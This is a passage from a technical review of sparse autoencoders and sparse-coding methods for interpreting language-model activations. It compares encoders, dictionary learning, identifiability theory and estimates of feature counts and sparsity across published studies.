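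The experiments compared four ways of finding the code. The first uses an ordinary SAE encoder, and the second uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an encoder with hidden layers. The third, sparse coding, has no encoder and optimises the codes and the dictionary together by gradient descent. The fourth, inference-time optimisation, keeps the dictionary of a trained SAE but optimises the code for each input instead of using the encoder. To separate encoding from dictionary learning, the comparison was run with the true codes given for training, with the true dictionary given, and with neither.

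| Given in training | Result relative to the SAE | Typical MCC | Typical MCC, unequal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| True codes | Widest MLP about 0.1 higher | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True dictionary | MLPs nearly 10% higher, inference-time optimisation highest | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither | MLPs slightly higher, sparse coding over 10% higher | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

The last column shows a variant in which a few features are active often and strongly and the rest rarely and weakly, following Zipf's law. Scores are comparable only within a row because the training objectives differ. Encoders trained on the true codes even scored lower than those that had to learn everything without them.

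The first row is the cleanest evidence for the gap because it uses no dictionary and the encoders differ only in their form. A larger version with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features gave a somewhat bigger difference between MLPs and the SAE. This result matters more than the small experiment's because basis pursuit can comfortably recover typical codes at this size.

When neither the codes nor the dictionary were known, optimising the code at inference time no longer helped much, presumably because the SAE's dictionary was wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later found that the dictionary matters more than the encoder. Sparse coding and MLPs both learned dictionaries that scored about 10 percent above the SAE's. Across a grid of other sizes, sparse coding beat the SAE almost everywhere, and by a larger margin where compressed sensing predicts recovery. MLPs did about as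 well as the SAE across that grid, so an encoder that could represent a better map does not necessarily learn one.

These differences probably understate the gap, because the sparse coding implementation was basic. A standard dictionary-learning routine from the scikit-learn library, run on the same kind of data, generally did better than all the methods in the table.

### What the extra accuracy costs

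O'Neill and colleagues count the arithmetic operations each method needs. An SAE needs about 4dm operations per input for encoding and decoding, and each step of inference-time optimisation needs about the same number. A hundred steps therefore need about a hundred times as many operations as the SAE. By their formulas, an MLP with 256 hidden units needs about 24 times as many as the SAE on the 16-feature problem.

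In training, MLPs of every width overtook the SAE after roughly the same total number of operations, about 3 × 10¹⁴ in the larger experiment. Sparse coding reached its higher score with about as many operations as the 256-unit MLP. However, that comparison understates the computation sparse coding needs, because the formula for its inference counts a single pass, whereas a new input needs many update steps.

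### GPT-2, and the case for weak encoders

In the same paper, O'Neill and colleagues tested 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Each method learned 16,896 directions from 406 million tokens. For per-input inference, they ran the locally competitive algorithm, in which active features suppress others that overlap with them, for 100 steps per batch.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | L0 | Median interpretability score |
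|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 0.070 | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each of 500 features, and a second copy used the explanation to predict where the feature would be active.

The MLP reduced the error by a tenth with fewer active entries, but it used about six times the compute per input, and twice the share of its latents never fired. The third row is weak evidence about per-input inference. No entry of its code was exactly zero, so its L0 depends on a cut-off of 10⁻⁵, and O'Neill and colleagues attribute the weak result to poor tuning. They did not test TopK encoders or matching pursuit.

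One argument for keeping encoders weak is that a language model's next layer also applies a linear map and a nonlinearity to the activations, so the model may never use a feature that only an elaborate decoder can find. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because activations are themselves the product of many layers of attention and feed-forward computation. The features from their MLP encoder were easier to explain than the SAE's, which is some evidence against the concern. But a feature can be easy to explain even if the model never uses it, and they did not test whether the model uses theirs.

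### Matching pursuit as an encoder

A different remedy is to build a classical recovery algorithm into the autoencoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) did this with matching pursuit, producing the MP-SAE that Vompa later compared with IHT-SAE. Each step selects the feature whose direction has the largest inner product with the residual, the part of the activation not yet explained, and adds that inner product to the feature's value. Training adjusts the dictionary through all these steps.

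The code (0.4, 1, 0), on which the one-step encoder failed, shows why this helps. The first step picks the second feature with a value of 0.8. Subtracting that feature's contribution raises the first feature's inner product from −0.1 to 0.3, and the second step picks the first feature. The estimated code is now (0.3, 0.8, 0), which has the right features but values that are still too low. Every further pair of steps removes three quarters of the remaining error. Orthogonal matching pursuit would have recovered the code exactly after two steps because it refits the values.

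Each step lowers the squared length of the residual by the square of the amount added, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse. A TopK SAE does not guarantee this when more latents are active. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, compares the two methods on a small language model trained on simple stories. It reports that the error of a TopK SAE trained with 100 active latents rose sharply when more were allowed at test time, while the error of an MP-SAE kept falling.

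Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK encoders on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. MP-SAE reconstructed the images better at every sparsity level, despite having half as many parameters, since it has no separate encoder weights. With ten active latents, it also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the one-step encoders levelled off. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found the same advantage at equal sparsity on four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer).

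Costa and colleagues also compared the dictionaries' coherence using the Babel function, which measures the largest total overlap between one direction and any r others. MP-SAE's dictionary was more coherent than the others, but the directions it selected for any one input overlapped less. A one-step encoder has no later step in which to remove interference, so training favours directions that are nearly at right angles, even if the model's features are not. If a model's features cluster by meaning, the encoder's limits will therefore distort the dictionary too. Matching pursuit can tolerate such clusters. Costa and colleagues cite a 2007 theorem under which it recovers the active features of a highly coherent dictionary, provided the large overlaps stay within small groups.

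One test in *From Flat to Hierarchical* is weaker evidence about encoders than it appears. It used 20 features in 20 dimensions, and nine of the features could be active only when a parent feature was. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged these child features with their parents, while MP-SAE recovered every feature exactly. But the merging occurred even when the feature directions were at right angles, where a single linear map could have read every feature perfectly. An amortisation gap can't explain the merging in that case. It happened because the training objective rewards sparser codes, and merging features makes the code sparser. MP-SAE also failed when features at the same level had correlations of 0.9.

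### Newer models, and better scores for the wrong reason

Tests on more recent language models also show that per-input inference improves reconstruction. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained TopK SAEs on four models, including Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, using an unusual dictionary whose entries are mostly zero. He then replaced the encoder with classical algorithms while keeping the dictionary fixed, which isolates the encoder's share of the error. Orthogonal matching pursuit gave the largest improvement of the algorithms he tried. His encoders had to use the transpose of the dictionary, though, so part of the improvement may come from lifting that restriction. Vompa's results for matching pursuit and IHT-SAE on Qwen3-4B and CLIP don't have this problem, but each encoder in those tests was trained with its own dictionary.

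Vafaii and colleagues went further and dropped the encoder from training. Their method, BeFOND, treats each latent as on or off and repeatedly revises the probability of each, so that evidence for one feature lowers the probability of others that would explain the same part of the activation. On synthetic data, these interactions mattered more as superposition increased, as one would expect if a one-step encoder loses more on denser layers. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND detected labelled concepts with single latents better than the SAEs they compared it with, and it kept improving up to 524,000 latents while the others largely levelled off. After training on about 6 million tokens, it matched SAEs trained on 8 billion. But BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is learned, so these gains can't all be attributed to better inference.

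Reconstruction can also improve while recovery gets worse. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features and varied the layer's width from 256 to 1,536 dimensions, with narrower layers having more superposition. As superposition increased, one-step SAEs explained less of the variance. MP-SAEs explained more, but their MCC and their accuracy in identifying active features both fell. With many overlapping directions to choose from, a greedy search can nearly always find one that fits what is left of the activation, whether or not that feature is active. Ranking these layers by an MP-SAE's reconstruction error would therefore wrongly make the narrowest look the easiest to decode.

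## When the feature directions must be learned as well

Compressed sensing methods such as FISTA and matching pursuit need to be given the feature directions, but an SAE has to learn them from activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that SAEs fail mainly at learning these directions.

### What the data must contain

No data can determine the order of the features or the lengths of their directions, since doubling a direction and halving its values leaves every activation unchanged. Everything else about the dictionary can be identified if the codes are sparse and the combinations of active features vary enough.

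Suppose every input has exactly two active features. Activations for inputs about French law lie in the plane spanned by the directions for "French" and "law". Activations for inputs about French cooking lie in another plane, and the two planes meet in the line along the "French" direction. With k active features, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces. Two subspaces that share exactly one feature meet only in that feature's line if the spark of A exceeds 2k, which is the same condition that makes k-sparse codes unique.

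If the "French" and "law" features always fired together, the data would determine only the plane spanned by their directions. Any two directions in that plane would give equally sparse codes, so sparsity alone would not be enough to identify the true pair.

The argument also requires many inputs with the same set of active features. With 100 active features out of a million, the same set practically never recurs, so a learning algorithm has to find the directions from inputs whose active sets almost all differ. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that the classical guarantees that a dictionary can be identified are useful only to the extent that the optimisation procedure can find it.

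### Testing on new combinations

In their experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues drew A at random and gave each active feature a value between 0 and 1. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. Every feature occurred in training, so only the combinations were new. The task was to decide whether x₁ was above 0.5.

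The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane show why this is hard for a linear probe. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe at right angles to a₂ can then answer perfectly. Suitably scaled, it returns x₁ for the first pair and −x₃, which is never above 0.5, for the other. On the new pair, the same probe returns x₁ − x₃, because a₃ = −a₁ − a₂. It misses three quarters of the inputs where x₁ is above 0.5, and its accuracy drops from 100 to 62.5 percent. (Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a general formula for a version in which a₁ is twice as long, where the accuracy at these angles is 75 percent.)

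Per-input inference should not have this problem, since it uses only the activation and the dictionary, not the combinations seen in training. The experiments compared four kinds of SAE (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit) with FISTA, whose dictionary came from one of three sources: the true A, a trained SAE, or classical dictionary learning. Classical dictionary learning alternates between finding codes with FISTA and adjusting the directions to fit them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this method DL-FISTA.

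### A sharp transition for FISTA and a plateau for SAEs

Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of dimensions for problems with 50 to 200 features, 3 to 10 of them active. FISTA with the true dictionary changed abruptly from poor to near-perfect recovery at about

d = C k log(m/k), with C ≈ 2.

For 100 features with ten active, this is 46 dimensions. Amelunxen and colleagues' effective-dimension calculation gives a threshold of about 33 for very large problems, so C = 2 is probably where recovery becomes reliable in small problems rather than a universal constant. In the running example, C = 2 would give about 1,840 dimensions, compared with 1,330 from Donoho and Tanner's formula.

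DL-FISTA followed the same curve but needed more dimensions, so learning the dictionary requires a layer with fewer features per dimension than using a known dictionary does. An experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with 1,000 features supports this. They widened the layer as the number of active features, k, increased, to stay within the compressed sensing bound. DL-FISTA did well with up to about ten active features but failed when there were many more, although FISTA with the true dictionary still worked.

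The SAEs improved a little with more dimensions, then levelled off at a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.2 to 0.5, even when the layer was wide enough for FISTA to recover the codes almost perfectly. The table compares the methods with ten active features and 5,000 training samples. The learned-dictionary rows cover the smaller problems, where classical dictionary learning succeeds.

| Source of the dictionary | Method for finding the code | Typical MCC |
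|---|---|---|
| True directions | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| Classical dictionary learning | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| SAE | SAE's own encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4, except TopK |

Replacing the encoder with FISTA made little difference for most SAEs, and starting FISTA from the SAE's code gave the same result as starting from zero. The learned feature vectors had the right lengths but the wrong directions. From these results, Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

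On new combinations, FISTA with the true dictionary predicted whether x₁ was above 0.5 with about 97 percent accuracy at every size. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA reached 92 percent, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe on the raw activations. A probe on the SAE's codes did no better than the one on the raw activations.

### Too little data, or too many features?

DL-FISTA's MCC fell to about 0.3 as the number of features grew to 10,000. The number of training samples stayed at 5,000, so with ten active features per sample, each of the 10,000 features appeared only about five times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take the decline as evidence that dictionary learning does not scale, but the small number of examples per feature could also explain it.

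In another of their experiments, with 100 features and 100 samples, each feature appeared about ten times and DL-FISTA scored about 0.5. With 1,000 samples, each appeared about 100 times and the score rose to 0.98. In the experiment with fixed data, 500 features would also appear about 100 times each, which is roughly where DL-FISTA stopped working well. A shortage of data could therefore explain the whole decline. Such a shortage is less likely with language models. The 406 million tokens that O'Neill and colleagues used for GPT-2 would contain about 40,000 examples of a feature that fires once in ten thousand tokens.

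More data did not fix the SAEs' poor performance. With 100 features, the TopK and ReLU SAEs stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 as the number of samples increased from 100 to 100,000, and the JumpReLU SAE fell below 0.1.

### The dictionary and the encoder can both be at fault

Barin-Pacela and colleagues sometimes blame the dictionary, but in an appendix they attribute the SAEs' plateau to the encoder. The plateau can't show that the encoder is responsible, because an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together and either could cause it. Replacing the encoder while keeping the dictionary fixed is a better test, but it also has weaknesses.

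The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did not produce sparse codes. With 100 features, they activated about 90 percent of their latents, and about a tenth of those matched features that were active, which is no better than chance. Their sparsity penalty was 10⁻⁴, compared with 0.1 for FISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues checked whether this mismatch mattered by varying FISTA's penalty, but that doesn't change how the SAEs were trained. Training that allows a dense code puts little pressure on an SAE to learn the true directions, so these results may reflect the penalty more than SAEs in general.

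The TopK SAE had to produce a sparse code, and most of its error seems to come from the encoder. With 100 features, its learned directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. FISTA scored 0.87 on new combinations using this dictionary, while the SAE's own codes scored at most about 0.45 at the same size in the experiment that varied the amount of data. About half the features the encoder selected were wrong.

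At 5,000 features, the TopK encoder selected almost entirely wrong features. According to the text, its directions were also poor, with a cosine of about 0.2 to 0.35 for all methods. But one figure's caption lists a TopK cosine above 0.9 at every size, so it is unclear how badly the TopK dictionary deteriorated.

The encoder may also be a cause of the poor dictionary. Classical dictionary learning fits its directions to codes that FISTA has corrected for interference, whereas an SAE fits them to codes computed in a single pass. Costa and colleagues found that one-step encoders favour directions nearly at right angles, which suggests that single-pass codes can distort the dictionary. Replacing the encoder after training can't undo any such distortion, so the test measures only the harm the encoder does once the dictionary is fixed.

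O'Neill and colleagues' comparison showed that an encoder can fail even with a perfect dictionary. In the three-direction example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that even SAEs trained on the true codes failed on the new pair. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units made recovery nearly perfect on the training pairs, but the encoder still mapped every activation from the new pair to features that had appeared together in training.

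The two explanations are therefore compatible. No encoder can recover the true code from a badly wrong dictionary, and a one-step encoder limits recovery mainly when the dictionary is good. A better encoder can still improve reconstruction when the directions are wrong, because it can find combinations of them that fit the activation. This may be why Mendoza-Smith saw reconstruction improve on language models when he replaced only the encoder.

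A rough calculation shows how much wrong directions can worsen reconstruction. If a learned direction has cosine c with the true one, the best multiple of it leaves 1 − c² of that feature's squared length unexplained. If these errors are independent and each active feature gets one latent, about the same fraction of the whole activation's squared length is unexplained. A cosine of 0.93 then leaves about 14 percent, far more than the 2.4 percent lost to interference in the earlier example with a correct dictionary. A cosine of 0.3 leaves 91 percent, although an SAE can reduce this by using extra latents.

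Even a flawed SAE dictionary can be a useful starting point. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the TopK SAE's directions to initialise classical dictionary learning on 100 features, the score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates. Dictionary learning that started from random directions took about 50 rounds to reach the same score.

### Probes on Pythia and Gemma

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the codes are useful for classifying text. They used layer 4 of Pythia-70M, with 2,048 latents, and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384. They trained a logistic probe on the codes for each of eight datasets. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

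| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE code | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| DL-FISTA code | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its average advantage over the raw activations was only 0.17 points on both models. On Pythia, this is about the size of the variation between training runs, and the dictionaries were learned from just 50,000 tokens.

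The results show that per-input inference is practical with 16,384 latents, and on Gemma it seems to preserve more useful information than the SAE. The two methods differ in both dictionary and encoder, so the experiment can't determine which one caused the improvement. The test texts also contain no deliberately withheld combinations, so the experiment doesn't test for the failure on new combinations that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in synthetic data.

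### Features that shrink or vanish

A mathematical account of what SAEs learn could explain these failures more directly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, attempt one for a simplified SAE that has no bias or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding:

z = ReLU(Wy),  ŷ = Wᵀz.

They assume that overlapping features form separate groups, such as antipodal pairs or triangles, whose directions are evenly spread and sum to zero. Their main theorem is that W = Aᵀ then minimises the reconstruction error. The SAE therefore learns the true directions, but its code, ReLU(AᵀAx), still contains interference.

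One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first feature has its own dimension, and the other two form an antipodal pair. For the feature values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2, so the first now appears strongest, and the third disappears. When the three features form a triangle instead, the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0) for the values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3).

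Most of the information is already missing from the activation, although Cui and colleagues attribute these losses to the SAE. The antipodal pair's activation keeps only the difference between the two values, 0.2, so no decoder could distinguish (1.0, 0.8) from (0.2, 0). The triangle's true code produces the same activation as (0.4, 0.2, 0), and a sparse decoder would return the latter. The encoder causes only the further change from (0.4, 0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0), which leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. The earlier example where (1, 1, 0) became (½, ½, 0) shows shrinkage by the encoder more clearly, because a better decoder could have recovered the true code there.

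The theorem's proof has a gap. Cui and colleagues show that with W = Aᵀ, the reconstruction error averages zero in every coordinate, because the directions in each group sum to zero. They infer that the gradient of the loss is zero and that the solution is therefore optimal. Neither step follows, since errors can be large while averaging zero, and a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum.

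The theorem is false as stated. It allows m or more latents, so an SAE for the triangle can have four. If the four latents point along the two coordinate axes and their negatives, the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. An SAE with W = Aᵀ reconstructs a₁ + a₂ at half its length. The formula ReLU(AᵀAx) correctly describes an encoder that uses the feature directions as probes, but minimising reconstruction error does not always produce that encoder.

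### How rare the features must be

When a single feature is active and no two directions have a positive overlap, the ReLU removes all interference. Cui and colleagues therefore prove that as the firing probability p approaches zero, W = Aᵀ recovers the features exactly.

Because the theorem requires that no two feature directions have a positive overlap, it covers at most two features per dimension, while the running example has 244. The directions reach this limit only when they form antipodal pairs along perpendicular axes.

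At these low densities, most readouts can be correct even if features aren't extremely rare. In the antipodal pair described earlier, an active feature is misread only when its partner is also active, which happens 1 percent of the time at p = 0.01. Extreme sparsity is necessary only for exact recovery on practically every input. In a layer with many features per dimension, k also matters.

Cui and colleagues conclude that full disentanglement is mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity. Their analysis doesn't establish this for SAEs in general, because a bias can filter out small positive interference and separate encoder weights allow better probes. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem better supports a limit on one-step encoders because it allows for both a bias and separate encoder weights.

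### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues also compare the error in the activation with the error in the code. When W = Aᵀ, the reconstruction error y − ŷ equals A(x − z), so

‖y − ŷ‖² − ‖x − z‖² = (x − z)ᵀ(AᵀA − I)(x − z).

The matrix AᵀA − I contains the overlaps between different features. If no features overlapped, the squared error in reconstructing the activation would equal the squared error in the code. With the antipodal pair, the code (0.5, 0.2, 0) reconstructs the activation perfectly, but its squared distance from the true code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) is 1.28.

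Cui and colleagues address this by multiplying the error in each dimension of the activation by a weight γᵢ, which replaces AᵀA with AᵀΓ²A, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of weights. Dimensions shared by several features should get smaller weights, to reduce the overlaps that make the two errors differ. Since the true features are unknown, they use each dimension's variance as a proxy for how few features share it, and set the weight to that variance raised to a power α.

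On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, reweighting reduced the error in the code when features fired often, while the reconstruction error barely changed. For Pythia-160M, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each of the 12 layers and scored their interpretability much as O'Neill and colleagues did for GPT-2. With α = 1, the average score rose from 76.1 to 79.8 percent, with gains between 0.8 and 6.9 points. With α = 0.5, the average gain was about 1.4 points, and scores fell slightly on two layers.

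The improvement in interpretability looks real, but the theory may not explain it. A latent can be easy to describe without matching a true feature. The weights apply to individual neurons, whereas interference depends on directions, so the derivation works best when each group of overlapping features has its own neurons. Weighting by variance could also backfire in models with massive activations, because the few dimensions that already dominate the training loss would dominate it even more.

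### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) generalises this analysis to SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. It also covers transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which encode several layers together. Cui is a co-author, so the two papers are not independent.

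To make the problem tractable, they replace the loss with a sum over inputs that have only one active feature. When p is at most 1/m, the error of this approximation is at most m²p²C, where C is the largest possible squared reconstruction error. The number of active features, k, averages pm, so the bound is C times the square of that average. The bound reaches C at p = 1/m, so it is informative only if fewer than one feature is active on average. The running example has 100 active features, which is far outside this range.

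Within the approximation, the loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature direction on its own:

aᵢ = D σ(Waᵢ) for every i,

where D is the learned dictionary, W the encoder and σ the activation function. If there are more latents than features, these equations have many solutions, and some recover no true feature at all. Tang and colleagues show an example with four features, where the SAE has almost zero loss although none of its directions match the true ones.

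An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without learning the true feature directions. Suppose four features point along the two axes of a plane and their negatives, and the SAE's four latents have the same arrangement rotated by 45 degrees. The SAE still reconstructs every activation, but each feature activates two latents at 0.71 instead of one latent at 1. This is a counterexample to Cui and colleagues' claim that the true directions are the unique solution when features are extremely rare and the number of latents equals the number of features.

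These examples are consistent with the classical results on identifying a dictionary, which require the learned codes to be as sparse as the true ones. The rotated solution uses two active latents where one would be enough. A penalty on the sum of the values would rule it out, since 0.71 + 0.71 is more than 1. A TopK encoder with a single active latent would also rule it out, but an SAE that allows too many active latents would not.

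Even an encoder that uses the true directions can fail badly without such a constraint. Tang and colleagues prove that using the true directions for both encoding and decoding keeps the loss small when the overlaps are tiny, but their bound on the loss grows with the square of the number of features. In the running example with random directions and a single active feature, about half a million other readouts are slightly positive. With a plain ReLU and no bias, their contributions make the reconstruction more than 100 times too long. A suitable bias or a TopK encoder prevents most of this, so results for bias-free ReLU encoders are weak evidence about practical SAEs on dense layers.

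### Getting stuck during training

Training may also fail to reach a good solution that exists. Tang and colleagues prove that their approximate loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, as long as each latent continues to respond to the same features. The loss is not convex in both together, so training can settle at a partial minimum, where changing the encoder or the decoder alone doesn't reduce the loss but changing both would.

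Their example has two features at right angles in two dimensions and two latents, of which only the most active one may fire. One latent responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other never fires. With the encoder fixed, (½, ½) is the best single reconstruction for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the decoder fixed, the encoder already gives the best response to each feature. The gradient is zero, and half of each feature's squared length remains unexplained, although giving each feature its own latent would reduce the error to zero.

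This may explain why some latents are dead, meaning they never fire, and why researchers find it useful to reinitialise them during training. Tang and colleagues propose a different remedy, called feature anchoring, which fixes some learned directions to known feature directions. They report much better recovery on synthetic data and real representations. The method requires knowing some directions in advance, so some features must first be found another way.

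The two features in the example don't overlap, so the layer has no superposition. Poor reconstruction can therefore result from training alone, and a higher error on one model than another is not by itself evidence that the first model packs its features more densely.

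## Estimating how many features a language model has and how many are active

To test whether density affects reconstruction, researchers need to estimate density without using reconstruction error. This requires estimating m, k and the overlaps between feature directions. Researchers can observe only a model's activations and weights, and most estimates of m and k begin by learning a dictionary from the activations.

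### Counting active features with sparse coding

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate k. Its method alternated between adjusting the dictionary by gradient descent and finding a code for each activation with a greedy search similar to matching pursuit. The objective was the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the code's values. The method has no one-step encoder, so the limits on such encoders don't apply to it.

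The obvious estimate of k is the number of nonzero entries in the code, but on synthetic data this was too high. Deng and colleagues preferred the ratio

S = ‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖∞,

the average sum of a code's values divided by the average largest value. If all active features have the same value, S equals k, and an entry close to zero adds almost nothing. They also used a normalised loss, which adds the squared reconstruction error divided by λ‖z‖∞ and so penalises codes that leave part of the activation unexplained.

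When the values are unequal, S can be far below k. In the earlier example of two layers with 100 active features each, S would be about 10 for the layer whose values fall off steeply and 47 for the other. S is an effective number of active features, whereas the compressed sensing thresholds depend on k.

Both measures gave accurate scores on synthetic activations with 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions until about 40 features were active, and then the scores levelled off. The active values were uniform between 0 and 1, so the correct score was half the number of active features, or about 20 at that limit.

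A low score means little if unstructured data can also produce one, so Deng and colleagues tried three controls: Gaussian noise, a heavy-tailed version with a few extremely long vectors, and vectors with random entries of +1 or −1. S and the normalised loss separated the sparse data from all three, but counting nonzero entries did not separate it from the heavy-tailed control. In 64 dimensions, even S and the normalised loss poorly distinguished data with 20 active features from the controls.

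They then measured token embeddings, the vectors that represent each vocabulary item before the model adds any context. The models were GPT-2, GPT-Neo, small models trained on TinyStories, and four sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. All the embeddings scored far below Gaussian noise, in the range where the measure was accurate on synthetic data. The score rose more slowly than the width of the embeddings, which suggests that wider models have fewer active features per dimension.

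The Gaussian control is weaker than it looks because it has equal variance in every dimension, while real embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Gaussian noise with nearly all its variance in 20 of 768 dimensions would also get a low score, even though it has no sparse features.

For later layers, Deng and colleagues tested only the four BERT models, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Activations were sparsest in the embedding layer, became less sparse with depth, and then became sparser again in the last layers, perhaps because those layers keep only the information needed for the prediction. But they used the same penalty λ for every layer of a model. If activations are larger in the middle layers, the same penalty discourages active entries less there, which could explain part of the pattern.

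### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate something closer to m. They add up each SAE latent's values over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share qᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ).

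If N latents have equal shares, F equals N. If four latents have shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, F is about 3.4. Their measure of superposition is F divided by d.

F can be lower than the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, although Bereska and colleagues interpret it as that number. Two independent features with shares of 99 and 1 percent give an F of 1.06, but storing both without interference takes two dimensions. F gives little weight to rare features, which are the easiest to store in superposition. If a model had a million features whose shares followed Zipf's law, with the i-th largest share proportional to 1/i, F would be about 11,000. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, that is fewer than three per dimension, while the actual number of features per dimension, m/d, would be 244.

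To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 dimensions at different levels of sparsity, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each. The F/d values from the SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' weights. The measure ranks toy models well, but a correlation doesn't test whether the absolute numbers are right. These models also had at most four features per dimension.

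F also depends on the SAE. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They tested this dependence on a network with 64 hidden neurons that solved parity problems. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing, apparently because the SAE was splitting single features into finer ones. With a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed features altogether.

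The results are plausible on small networks. Transformers that reverse short sequences had 12 effective features, and those that sort them had 10. When Bereska and colleagues compressed these transformers into fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed and F never rose above d, probably because most features in such tasks are always active. In a network learning modular addition, F dropped sharply when the network stopped memorising and began to generalise.

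They measured only one language model, Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, using SAEs from earlier work. In one of its early feed-forward layers, 21,000 latents were active at least occasionally and F was 5,600, or 11 per dimension. (A figure caption gives 10,000 for the same layer.) F rose in the early layers, fell through the middle, then rose again before a final decline. This need not match the pattern in BERT, because F is closer to a count of all features and S to a count of active ones. Bereska and colleagues recommend F only for comparing networks analysed with the same SAE settings.

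### Is there a correct L0?

The researcher chooses an SAE's L0, so it can't simply be used as an estimate of k. But *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions.

Mixing features reduces the reconstruction error when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is allowed too few active latents. Suppose features 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ and always have value 1 when active. Half of the inputs activate only feature 2, and the other half activate both. An SAE with the true directions but only one active latent per input misses a feature whenever both are active. If it learns the directions a₂ and a₁ + a₂ instead, it reconstructs every input perfectly, but the latent that should represent feature 1 then contains just as much of feature 2.

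Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on five features at right angles to each other, of which two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but with an average L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. If one feature tended to fire with the others, their latents gained a positive component of its direction, and if it tended not to fire with them, the component was negative.

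In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true directions had 4.88 at the same L0. Choosing the SAE with the lower error would therefore give the wrong dictionary. Too high an L0 also made some latents mix features, but many stayed correct. Training that started with a high L0 and lowered it to 11 still recovered the features, but training that started with too low an L0 never fully recovered them.

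Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a score to find the right L0 without knowing the features. They take the inner product of every learned direction with every activation in a batch and sort the results. The score is the value that, on average, n latents per input exceed. If n is larger than k, a latent at that rank should be inactive, and with the correct dictionary its inner product should be close to zero. Directions that mix features pick up other active features, which raises the score. In the 50-feature test, the score and the average absolute cosine between learned directions were both lowest at the true L0 of 11.

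They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In the three layers they tested, the score rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. On layer 12 of Gemma, the score was lowest at an L0 between 200 and 250 for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents across a batch. Probes limited to a few latents also performed best near this L0 across more than 100 classification tasks. This agreement is the best evidence for the estimate, because the tasks are independent of the score.

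The upper end is less clear. On layer 5 of Gemma, the score was nearly flat above an L0 of 200. On layer 12, some latents appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared more mixed, so different latents may have different ideal L0s. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, also lost much less probing accuracy at high L0.

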